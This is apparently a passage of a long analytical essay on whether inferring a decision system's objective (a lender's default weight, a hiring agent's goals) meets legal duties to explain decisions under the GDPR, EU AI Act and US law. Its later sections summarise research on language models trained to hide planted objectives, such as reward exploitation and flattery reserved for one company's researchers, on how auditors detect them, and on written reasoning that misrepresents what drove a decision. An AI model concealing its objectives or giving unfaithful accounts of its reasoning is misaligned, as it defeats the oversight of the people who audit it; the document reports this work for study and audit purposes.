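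Another approach is to recover the reward in a readable form. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write candidate reward functions as computer code and searches for one that fits an expert's behaviour. A person can then read and run the code, but different rewards can still fit the same behaviour. The two sets of rewards that explain the lender's starter loans equally well could both be written in a few clear lines.

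*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) presents a method that infers a driver's motives from behaviour and states them in a sentence. The method simulates the driver's alternatives at a given moment and finds weights for aims such as speed and safe distance that would favour what the driver did. It then simulates the same moment without another car's manoeuvre to see whether the driver's best choice changes. One resulting explanation is that the green car slowed down because another car overtook it, "as green wishes to prioritise safety".

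The part about the other car is easier to check than the part about safety. Howard and colleagues used 115 scenes from German motorways to test whether the method correctly identified which vehicles affected each other. That test doesn't establish whether the drivers had the motives the method attributed to them. The method also infers the weights from a single decision, and from one decision about Ms K we can infer only that W is above 3,000 euros.

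Explaining a recovered reward can still help people improve it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people corrected a robot's learned reward by physically guiding it through a task. Some were told which features the robot had misunderstood, while others watched its behaviour or had no guidance. Corrections made after an explanation improved the reward most, provided the learning method also accounted for how reliable each demonstration was. The explanations did not significantly change how much effort people reported.

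### Two cases where the target mattered

An objective also includes what the system is meant to predict or find, and this can matter more than any of the weights. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial algorithm of a type that affected millions of patients in the United States. Health systems used it to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

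The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients because they had unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A feature attribution could have correctly identified which items in a patient's record lowered her score, and a counterfactual could have correctly shown that more hospital visits would have raised it. Neither would have shown that the score measured spending, which she needed to know to argue that it was the wrong basis for offering help.

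Obermeyer and colleagues could not have proved the bias from the objective alone, without evidence of how ill the patients were. But the objective explained where the disparity came from and pointed to a remedy. The case also shows why W would be an incomplete account of a lender's aims. If the lender's p measured the chance of any missed payment instead of the chance of a real loss, Ms K would need to know that as well as W.

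In US tax audits, changing the selection target affects who gets audited. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not consider race when selecting returns. The analysis covered more than 148 million returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. Much of the gap came from audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of these claims but faced 43 per cent of the audits, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

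Elzayn and colleagues modelled which returns the IRS would have selected under different objectives, such as minimising the "no-change rate" (the share of audits that find nothing to correct) or finding as much unpaid tax as possible. Suppose one return has an 80 per cent chance of understating tax by $500, and another has a 30 per cent chance of understating it by $10,000. An algorithm designed to minimise the no-change rate would select the first return because it is more likely to contain an error. An algorithm designed to find the most unpaid tax would select the second because its expected understatement is $3,000, compared with $400 for the first.

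| What the selection aims for | Effect on audits of Black taxpayers |
|---|---|
| Few audits that find nothing | Tends to raise the rate |
| Wrongly claimed refundable credits | Tends to raise the rate |
| The most underreported tax | Does not lead to a higher rate than for others |

Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* reports that algorithms focused on the total amount underreported led to Black taxpayers being audited less than others. To distinguish the three aims, an explanation has to be more precise than "find errors in tax returns," which would describe all of them. An audited taxpayer who learned only which entries on her return had triggered the audit could not tell that an algorithm with a different aim might not have selected her.

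### What the recovered range can tell Ms K

In the tax and health-care cases, the important fact was the target that people had chosen. Ms K's case also depends on an exact number. Suppose an analyst knows the formula for p but has to infer W from the decisions about her and Mr L. Those two decisions put W above 3,000 euros and no higher than 6,000. The analyst can then work out which changes would have got her the loan.

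| Ms K's application with | p | Approved if W is at most | What the range shows | Result with the true W of 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 0.10 | 6,000 | Approved | Approved |
| One late payment | 0.15 | 4,000 | Unclear | Refused |
| Nine years in the job | 0.13 | 4,615 | Unclear | Approved |
| Three late payments | 0.25 | 2,400 | Refused | Refused |

The analyst can tell Ms K that she would have got the loan if she had made no late payments, because every W in the range leads to that result. If she had made one late payment, the answer would depend on whether W is above 4,000, and the range includes values above and below that.

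Choosing a single figure, such as the 4,000 or 6,000 euros that the two margin methods gave, would hide this uncertainty. With 4,000, the analyst would wrongly tell Ms K that one late payment would have been acceptable. With 6,000, the analyst would correctly say that one late payment was too many but wrongly say that nine years in the job would not have been enough.

For questions about Ms K's own data, the range adds little to what the decisions already show. Anyone who assumes the system has a cut-off can see that it would approve people no riskier than Mr L and refuse people at least as risky as Ms K. Someone who can submit test applications could enter her details with one late payment and see the refusal without estimating W.

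The range is more useful for questions about the lender's business. If the lender earned 1,200 euros on each loan instead of 600, it would have approved Ms K with any W in the range, since even 6,000 × 0.20 is only 1,200. She could not have learned that from her own data. But a system with a fixed cut-off would have refused her however much the lender earned.

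## Does a recovered objective meet the duty? The argument premise by premise

Suppose Ms K's lender has inferred from its system's decisions that the system weighs a default at 4,500 euros, and puts that figure in its reply to her. The best argument that this reply satisfies the lender's duty to explain has six premises. They follow the GDPR as the Court of Justice interpreted it in a 2025 judgment, because that judgment describes in the most detail what an explanation must contain.

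1. The lender must explain the principles it actually applied.
2. What a system optimises is one of those principles.
3. The recovered objective is what the system optimises.
4. Put into words, the objective is intelligible.
5. It shows how Ms K's own data led to the refusal.
6. It lets her contest the refusal.

Some of these premises hold only for certain systems, and the one about Ms K's own data is false as it stands.

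### What the lender has to explain

The opening premise comes almost word for word from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But the Court required an explanation of the "procedure and principles", so a lender that names one principle may leave out most of what it owes. Górski lists what the data protection guidelines behind the judgment expect a controller to cover:

- the categories of data
- why they are pertinent
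- how the controller builds a profile from them
- why the profile is relevant to the decision
- how the controller uses the profile to decide

The lender's W helps with the last item and has little bearing on the others.

The Court did not adopt this list, and it quoted a passage from the same guidelines that accepts either the rationale or the criteria. But it separately required that people be able to understand which of their data the system used, so the premise is correct but incomplete. The argument fails at this premise under US credit law, because creditors must give the principal reasons for a refusal, which are facts about the applicant.

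### Whether an aim is a principle

Two proposals in philosophy support treating an aim as a principle. In *Transparency As Design Publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) argue for explaining an algorithm as a product that people designed to serve certain goals, and for reporting how far it achieves them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of explanation the design stance. Under their proposal, Ms K's lender would state that it built the system to make profitable loans and report how well the system does so.

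*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* relies instead on Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour by attributing beliefs and aims. People justify their own decisions this way. A loan officer, for example, can say that she thought an applicant too risky without describing what happened in her brain. The paper argues that algorithmic decisions should meet the same standard, not a higher one. Because the intentional stance starts from what the system does, it suits a recovered objective, whereas the design stance suits a specified one.

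In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that some situations justify demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people. The GDPR already demands more, since its duty to give information about the logic involved applies to automated decisions but not to a loan officer's own judgement.

Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, points out that in large decision systems some people set the goals, others develop the criteria and others apply them to cases, so they depend on explanations from one another. Someone who knows only the goal can't tell whether the criteria serve it. For example, the goal of avoiding bad loans is compatible with almost any lending criteria, including poor ones.

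Ms K's lender has a good answer to this, because W is part of its criterion and the system multiplies W by her risk each time it decides. Other objectives have an effect only during training. The system that settled on a cut-off of 17 per cent was trained with a W of 4,500, but nobody applied that figure to any applicant. It explains why the developers built the system as they did, but the principle the system applied was the 17 per cent cut-off. An objective therefore counts as a principle "actually applied" when the system uses it to decide, but it is doubtful that it counts when it only shaped the training.

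### Whether the recovered objective is the real one

A recovered objective is often a range. The decisions about Ms K and Mr L put W between 3,000 and 6,000 euros, and the lender could truthfully tell Ms K so. Nothing in the judgment requires a single figure. A sensible test is whether every value in the range gives the same answer to her question. The range from a record of every possible application, about 4,286 to 4,615 euros, passes because any value in it would produce the same decision for every applicant at current earnings. The range from the two decisions fails because it leaves open whether one late payment would have been acceptable. A lender that can run test applications on its own system has no good excuse for leaving the range that wide.

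It is harder to say whether an objective that merely predicts the decisions is one the lender "actually applied". Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of aims and beliefs that tracks the system's behaviour will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified. Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations, and Ms K's is one of them.

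As the lender's case showed, two systems with different values of W and different risk estimates can make the same decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König help show why the difference matters by separating the decision-maker's norms, including the level of risk it has chosen to accept, from its beliefs about the person. They call a decision "epistemically contestable" if it departs from what the decision-maker's own threshold would require, given the true probability for someone with that person's data.

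| | W of 4,500, accurate risks | W of 2,500, risks overstated by 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk the lender accepts | 13.3% | 24% |
| Ms K's risk inside the system | 20% | 36% |
| Ms K's actual risk | 20% | 20% |
| Decision | Refused | Refused |
| Correct by the lender's own standard? | Yes | No |

In the second case, the lender should have approved her by its own standard. Both descriptions fit every decision the lender has made, but only the second gives her grounds to have the refusal reversed. The Court tied the right to an explanation to people's ability to contest decisions, which is a good reason to read "actually applied" as referring to what happens inside the system, not only to the pattern in its results.

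On that reading, a lender may present a recovered objective as its principle only after checking it against the system's internal risk estimates or its code. If the system is a large model with no separate estimate to check, the lender can still honestly say that the system behaves as if it gave a default a certain weight, but that might not meet the duty.

It is safer to use recovered objectives to test the explanations that companies give. With a list of other applicants' scores, like the one the expert in CK's case asked for, a regulator could infer the weights behind a company's decisions and compare them with the company's account. The regulator would only need to know that the stated objective didn't fit the decisions, not exactly which objective the system had.

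### Two replies to Ms K

An explanation by objective is attractive mainly because it is short. Suppose a lender writes to Ms K, "We weigh income against defaults." The sentence is true and has no technical terms, but it is nearly useless to her because another lender with a W of 2,500, which would have approved her, could send the same one. She might also take "income" to mean her salary, when it means the lender's earnings. This reply is at best easy to understand, and the Court held that the information must also be useful.

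A second lender writes, "We give a default a weight of 4,500 euros." This is a real disclosure, which a competitor might pay for, but Ms K can't do much with it on its own. She doesn't know what the lender earns on a loan, so she can't work out the cut-off, and she doesn't know her estimated risk. The table shows how much more she could work out with each addition to the lender's reply.

| What the lender tells her | What she can work out |
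|---|---|
| "We weigh income against defaults" | Nothing that distinguishes this lender from one that would have approved her |
| W is 4,500 euros | How cautious the lender is, if she can find another lender's figure |
| It also earns 600 euros on a loan | The lender refuses anyone with a risk above 13.3 per cent |
| It also put her risk at 20 per cent | Why it refuses someone with her risk |
| It also used her two late payments and two years in the job, with the points each added or removed | Which facts raised her risk, and which changes would have reversed the decision |

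A lender could also put its objective in a form that lawyers already use. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe a way to represent a legal precedent with three rules, one for each side and one that decides which prevails. In Ms K's case, the expected earnings favour approval, the risk of default favours refusal, and the risk prevails when it exceeds 13.3 per cent. Someone could follow this without multiplying anything. An objective with forty weighted terms would be much harder to put in this form, and the studies of reward functions found that people understand long lists of weights less well.

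The premise about intelligibility is therefore true of simple objectives. The trouble is that the easiest version to understand tells Ms K the least.

### One person's refusal

Mr L applied to the same lender, which used the same W, and got a loan. Because W was identical in both cases, it can't explain why the results differed. They differed because of the late payments and the years in the job, which W doesn't contain.

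But this depends on which comparison Ms K is making. Prajescu and Confalonieri note that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. If Ms K wants to know why the lender refused her and approved Mr L, she needs to hear about her data. But W may be a complete answer if she is asking why this lender refused her when another would have approved her on the same facts.

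The GDPR requires an answer to the first of these questions. An objective might once have been enough. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the aggregate weights that applied across all cases. But in 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the explanation must also cover the individual result, so a statement about all applicants is no longer enough by itself.

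The obvious repair is to add the prediction model and the person's data. The lender could write:

"You had made two late payments and had been in your job for two years, so we estimated your chance of default at 20 per cent. The late payments raised the estimate by 10 points, and your time in the job lowered it by 2. We refuse anyone above 13.3 per cent because we earn 600 euros on a loan and count a default as a loss of 4,500 euros."

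This letter would probably meet the duty, but it would probably still do so if the lender deleted everything after "13.3 per cent". The facts about Ms K and the cut-off satisfy the Court's requirements. The objective adds the reason for the cut-off, which is worth having but optional here, and the argument was meant to show that the objective itself could serve as the explanation.

The repair also works best when the formula is as simple as this lender's. If the estimate of 20 per cent came from a model with a thousand inputs, the lender would need a feature attribution or a counterfactual to explain it, and knowing W would not help the lender make the choices those methods involve.

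### Contesting an error and contesting a policy

If both of Ms K's late payments belonged to someone else, W would not help her discover this. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. They conclude that the best way to find such errors is for the bank to show the applicant her record and ask whether it is correct.

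The lender's cut-off becomes useful once she has found the error. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn the decision. A wrong entry in her file should start a review. To overturn the refusal, she has to show that correcting the entry changes the result. Removing both late payments lowers her risk to 10 per cent, below the cut-off, but removing only one leaves it at 15 per cent, so the lender would still have refused her. She needs the 13.3 per cent cut-off to make this argument, but not the W behind it.

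She might instead accept that her data are correct and object to the policy. The exact W is most valuable here. If she had asked to borrow 3,000 euros, she could ask how a default could cost the lender 4,500. The lender might point to the cost of collecting debts, but they would at least be arguing about the policy itself. She could not raise that question if the lender had told her only "We weigh income against defaults".

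The GDPR gives her a right to contest "the decision", but it is unclear whether this includes the policy behind it. According to the Court of Justice, the right of access should let people check that a company processes their data lawfully, so they can challenge a policy that breaks discrimination law. They probably cannot challenge one that is merely too cautious, because private lenders are largely free to choose how much risk they accept. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be able to challenge a decision in a "real, profound and promising way", but the Court of Justice required only that they can exercise their rights "effectively".

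Huang and Grote also point out that an individual who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas the developers of a model and the institutions that use it have to show that it is reliable. On this view, W matters more to a regulator or a consumer group than to Ms K.

Even a challenge to a policy may depend more on the model's inputs than on its aim. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities used a risk model that was twice as likely to flag people as possible fraudsters if they had dual nationality. Nobody would have contested the stated aim of finding fraud. The affected families needed to know whom the model was flagging and on what basis.

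### The argument from public law

The case for explaining a decision by its objective is stronger in US public law. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which means letting the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which means giving reasons for it. They argue that agencies can give adequate reasons for machine-learning decisions even if nobody can describe the model's inner workings in ordinary language. An agency would disclose the objective function and the outcome variable, which is what the algorithm predicts.

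How far this gets the agency depends on the legal test.

| Test | What the agency has to provide | Role of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis, under substantive due process | The outcome variable and the objective function | Enough, together with the outcome variable |
| Procedural due process, for decisions about individuals | Those two items, the person's own data, the algorithm's error rate, and checks that it ran correctly | One part of the reasons |
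| Arbitrary-and-capricious review, under administrative law | Reasons for choosing that outcome variable and objective, and evidence that the algorithm achieves it | Something the agency has to defend |

The rational basis test is very easy to pass because the agency doesn't have to state a reason, as long as one could support what it did. Procedural due process can require much more for individuals, as a case about Houston teachers shows. The school district rated teachers with a vendor's secret algorithm and used the ratings as a basis for dismissals. In 2017, a federal court rejected the claim that relying on the algorithm was irrational, even though outsiders could not replicate the scores. But it let the teachers' procedural claim proceed, because they could not challenge their scores without access to the calculations.

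In the Wisconsin case of *Loomis*, a defendant objected to a secret risk score that a judge had considered at sentencing. He lost, partly because he could check the answers and public records the company used to calculate it, though he never learned how the company weighted them. In both cases, the procedural claim depended on whether the person could verify the result, and stating the algorithm's aim would not have made that possible.

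US courts are also willing to trust a model they can't follow in detail. Coglianese and Lehr cite a 2011 ruling on beluga whales in Alaska, in which the court upheld an agency's extinction forecast because independent scientists had reviewed the model and it was the best available. The court did not examine how the model worked. An agency that can state its objective and show that its algorithm achieves that objective accurately would have a good chance of winning before such a court.

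Coglianese and Lehr assume that the agency knows its algorithm's objective. They write that disclosing it reveals the goal the algorithm "in fact attempted to achieve", but a trained system can learn a goal that differs from the one its designers specified. A recovered objective could provide evidence that the system pursued the stated goal, but it would not help an agency that had never chosen one. If the agency discovered only in court that its system treated wrongly paying a benefit as ten times worse than wrongly refusing one, it could not show that officials had considered that trade-off when they adopted the system. Any defence of the trade-off would be an after-the-fact rationalisation, which US courts reject.

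The duty to give reasons also exists outside the United States. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites *Kranti Associates*, a 2010 ruling in which India's Supreme Court based the duty on natural justice, and argues that it applies to an administrative decision whatever technology assisted it. But private lenders have no general duty to defend their policies in this way, so the argument from public law does little to help Ms K.

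### Justification or evidence in place of explanation

Several writers think the law should require something else altogether. According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), someone who asks why a company refused her a credit card wants to hear reasons that justify the refusal, as well as its causes.

Górski builds a legal argument on this by distinguishing how someone reached a decision (the context of discovery) from the reasons they give for it (the context of justification). Nobody expects a judge to describe her stray thoughts during a case. But a judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert has decided, and Górski holds a bank that relies on a credit score to the same standard. On this view, even a perfectly recovered W would be the wrong kind of explanation, because it describes how the system reached its result, not why that result was reasonable and lawful.

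This is a persuasive description of what applicants want, but it has a serious weakness as a replacement for explanation, because a company can justify a decision that it reached in some other way, as the employer with the address rule might have done. Górski suggests that language models might eventually help draft justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact. The Court's phrase "actually applied" protects Ms K against a fluent defence of a rule that the lender never used, and a duty to justify would need to keep that protection. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists four functions of explanations: to state what influenced the result, why the standards are just, how to correct or review the result, and who is responsible. Performing one does not automatically perform the others.

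Freiesleben and colleagues would give people evidence instead. They prove that even when a counterfactual or a feature attribution conflicts with a sound intuition about how a model should behave, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong about someone similar to the person complaining, not that it is wrong about that person. They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

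One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trained ten equally accurate models by the same process, and seven would refuse Ms K while three would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least three of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. She could reasonably ask why her loan should depend on which one the lender happened to use.

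Incorrect data are another ground. Like Huang and Grote, the paper proposes letting people test altered applications, here to see whether correcting the data would change the result. People could also submit facts the system never considered. Ms K might show that both late payments date from a month she spent in hospital, which could make them a poor guide to how she will pay in future.

All of this evidence, though none of it is an objective, bears on whether the lender misjudged her by its own standard, so she needs to know what that standard is. She can learn from the cut-off, or from the W the lender derives it from, how low her risk would have to be. The exact W would help most in disputes about whether the standard itself is acceptable, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

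They argue that the GDPR may already give people these kinds of evidence, partly because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view and recital 71 asks controllers to minimise errors. The case is fairly strong for submitting new facts but weaker for the results of alternative models, because the Court required an explanation of what the controller applied, and the controller did not apply those models. Training them would also cost money, and giving applicants access to the controller's model could expose trade secrets.

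### A verdict for each duty

A recovered objective does not by itself satisfy any of the lender's duties to Ms K. At best it gives the reason for a cut-off, and the lender must also give an account of her data. The exact W adds useful information to that account if the lender has confirmed that its system uses W, but a vague reply such as "We weigh income against defaults" adds almost nothing.

The two provisions for which an objective can be sufficient protect people less directly. The rational basis test sets a low bar for government action. Point 2(b) of Annex IV to the AI Act uses the words "designed to optimise for", which refer to the specified objective. A recovered objective would show whether the design had worked, which the provision doesn't require.

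In the table, "useful in part" means the objective could be part of a compliant explanation but could not replace the rest of it.

| Duty | Verdict on a recovered objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Useful in part | It can explain the cut-off but not how the person's data led to the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Useful in part | It may be a main element of the decision, but it omits the reasons of any human who made it |
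| AI Act, Article 13 | Useful in part | It helps a deployer interpret an output such as "refuse" |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | Useful in part as a check | The specified objective is sufficient for the words "designed to optimise for" |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Useful in part | It helps explain the assessment's effect on the decision but not the assessment |
| Regulation B and the FCRA | Beside the point | The notices must name facts or factors specific to the applicant |
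| Colorado's AI law, on refused loans | Beside the point | The customer is entitled to see the data |
| California's rules | Useful in part | It helps explain how the business used the output |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 9 | Useful in part | It can give the relative importance of the parameters if they are themselves the platform's aims |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Useful in part | A suspended courier also needs to know what she did |
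| French administrative code | Useful in part | It may reveal priorities, but the body must also disclose the data and the operations |
| Italian Council of State rulings | Useful in part | It covers the priorities, and the rulings require every aspect |
| US rational basis test | Sufficient with the outcome variable, if it matches the real goal | The action needs only a conceivable legitimate reason |
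| US procedural due process | Useful in part | The person also needs her data, the error rate and proof that the system ran correctly |
| US arbitrary-and-capricious review | Useful in part | The agency must justify having chosen the objective |

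## The goals of AI agents built on language models

Ms K's lender used a system that made one kind of decision with a fixed formula. Many companies now use AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the features that set agents apart: they split a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools such as databases and email, carry out intermediate steps without asking for approval, change records or send messages, and adjust their plans to the results.

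Most agents run on a general-purpose language model. A developer trains the model on large amounts of text and then refines it, often with a reward based on human ratings of its answers. Such a system has no objective function that anyone could look up. The company using the agent gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as "find the best applicants", and the agent works out what "best" means as it works. An agent may also serve several parties at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, whose interests may conflict.

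### Five candidates for the goal

Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a warehouse manager job and uses an agent to screen them, which a vendor built on another company's language model. The agent rejects Ms T, who has eight years' experience, split evenly by a two-year break to care for her father. Someone who asks what the agent was trying to achieve could get five different answers.

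| Candidate | In this case | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instruction | "Invite the ten applicants most likely to do well in the job" | The employer |
| The developer's published specification of behaviour | Follow customers' instructions, but don't discriminate unlawfully | Anyone who reads it |
| The training reward | Give answers that human raters prefer | The model's developer |
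| The goal inferred from behaviour | Choose experienced applicants without career breaks | Anyone who can test the agent |
| The goal the agent reports | "I selected the applicants with the most relevant experience" | Anyone who asks the agent |

The instruction, the specification and the reward are all specified objectives, but different people wrote them for different purposes. The employer's instruction is accurate but does not mention career breaks. The specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave, so it is a standard for judging the agent, not evidence of what the agent did. The reward shaped the model long before Ms T applied, and nobody used it to assess her application.

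Only the inferred goal shows that she lost the interview because of the break. If women take such breaks more often than men, it could also give her grounds to complain of discrimination. The agent's own account would leave her thinking that eight years was too little, even though it sounds like an explanation.

### Reconstructing the training reward

Researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward that shaped a language model from its answers. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They rewarded the models for avoiding toxic language, then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. On 500 test sentences, the best recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text 84 per cent of the time for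 the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

These results depended on good examples of the behaviour the training was meant to produce. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The method also recovered many rewards instead of one. Eight performed about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits its needs, but it is a weakness for an employer that has to describe the principle its system actually applied.

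*IR³* starts from the change that training makes. In the standard setup, a developer trains the model to earn reward while keeping it close to its earlier version. The reward for an answer is then:

reward = β × log(chance of the answer after training / chance before training) + constant

Here β measures how strongly training kept the model close to its earlier version, and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If training doubled the chance of a polite rejection letter and halved the chance of a blunt one, the polite letter's reward must be higher by β × log 4, or about 1.4β. Calculating the constant is impractical because it depends on every possible answer. The method therefore trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of answers that otherwise come from the earlier version.

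The researchers checked the results against five known reward models. The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the real ones did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and matched them on which of two answers was better 84 to 88 per cent of the time. New models trained on the recovered rewards were hard to tell from the originals. A separate language model used as a judge chose the new models' answers in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

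The recovered reward can also reveal bad habits. In one test, 22 of its features rewarded padding, such as restating a point or adding unnecessary caveats. But finding such features takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of the habit, so the method works best for faults that someone already suspects.

Both methods compare the trained model with an earlier version or with examples of undesirable output. The developer has these, but an employer that rents the model usually doesn't. Even from a perfect reconstruction, Ms T would find out only that the model had learned to give answers people like.

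### Auditing for hidden objectives

Researchers can also plant a goal in a model to test whether outsiders can discover it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), teams of human auditors examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026).

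Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of a language model, using four training methods for each, producing 56 models. Some behaviours were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain situations, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

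The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent, partly because the model's answers then included false confessions. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

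Models with one of the planted behaviours gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, but a tool that made the model write the user's side exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models. An employer's recruitment agent could similarly favour former employees of one company and still pass a general test.

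The experiment may overstate how well audits work on ordinary models, because deliberately planted behaviours can leave clearer traces than those that emerge gradually in training. A more capable auditor might do better. Either way, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. An employer also can't give Ms T ten guesses, so its explanation has to meet a higher standard than this test did.

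### Priorities inferred from choices about applicants

An employer can learn more about how a language model makes hiring decisions by watching it choose between applicants. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) used 70,800 paired choices per model, covering 177 occupations, to infer how much weight language models give to applicants' characteristics. It compared nine base models with versions that developers had tuned to follow instructions.

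| Characteristic | Weight before tuning | Weight after tuning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.025 | +0.136 | 5.5 times |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.094 | 4.9 times |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.072 | 2.1 times |
| Grades | +0.134 | +0.477 | 3.6 times |
| Work experience | +0.064 | +0.403 | 6.3 times |

After tuning, the models favoured women and Black applicants more strongly and penalised applicants with a disability more heavily. But the weights on grades and work experience also grew. Part of the change may be due to the tuned models choosing more consistently, which would make every weight look larger. Relative to the weight on work experience, all three demographic weights shrank.

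Results also vary between models and settings. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for jobs, credit and rental housing. All 18 rated Black applicants higher than otherwise identical white applicants for jobs, but only 14 did so for credit. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested one model on lending decisions and found that approvals didn't differ between applicants with typically Black and typically white names. The paper argues that a model can produce fair results and still be biased internally. An employer therefore can't infer its agent's priorities from a published study and has to test the agent with the instructions the employer gives it.

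Suppose Ms T's employer does so. It runs her application 100 times, and the agent rejects her in 80 runs. When the employer removes the career break from her CV, the agent rejects her in only 10 of 100 runs. The break clearly matters, but the agent wrote a new selection rule in each run, and in 20 runs the rule ignored the break. The inferred goal describes what the agent tends to do, whereas the GDPR entitles Ms T to know what it did in the run that rejected her. The tests also can't establish whether the agent treats unbroken employment as valuable in itself or as a sign of good performance, which is the familiar problem of separating aims from beliefs.

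### The agent's own account

Asking the agent to explain its decision would be easier than recovering its objective function. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an employer could save that text.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tested how far written reasoning explains differences in hiring decisions. It compared the reasoning for identical CVs with either a Black woman's or a white man's name, and sorted the sentences into 16 groups. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified, for example, made a rejection much more likely. On average, differences in the sentences used accounted for 77.5 per cent of the effect of the applicant's race and gender on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

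The written reasoning was therefore connected to the decision, and an auditor who compared many examples could learn a lot from it, but an applicant reading only her own file would learn less. She would read that she was overqualified, which sounds like an ordinary reason, and couldn't tell that her name had affected how likely the model was to give that reason.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) describes earlier work by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. In a separate experiment, Veldanda told five models what the decision was and asked them only to explain it. The 80 scenarios covered hiring, credit, medicine and law, and each came in two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually signalled by the name. The explanations in each pair differed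 in length by an average of 30 words, with a median of 13.5. The main test counted differences in either direction, so it doesn't show that one group consistently received worse explanations.

To measure how closely explanations matched decisions, Veldanda also asked the same models to justify the opposite decision in each scenario, and they almost always did. A model that can do this can justify Ms T's rejection regardless of what caused it.

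Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Veldanda cites research by Lanham and colleagues, who found that the written reasoning of larger models was often a less faithful guide to their answers. Future models might also solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, or control what the written reasoning reveals. An employer that relies on this text may find it less informative after the next update.

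### Which step is the decision?

The law gives Ms T rights over a "decision", but the agent's work has several stages at which an applicant can drop out.

| Stage | What happens | Applicants eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The agent searches for people with at least five years' experience without a break | 140 |
| Score | The language model rates the remaining 60, and the agent shortlists 15 | 45 |
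| Review | A recruiter reads the 15 files and chooses ten | 5 |
| Notify | The agent sends ten invitations and 190 rejections | 0 |

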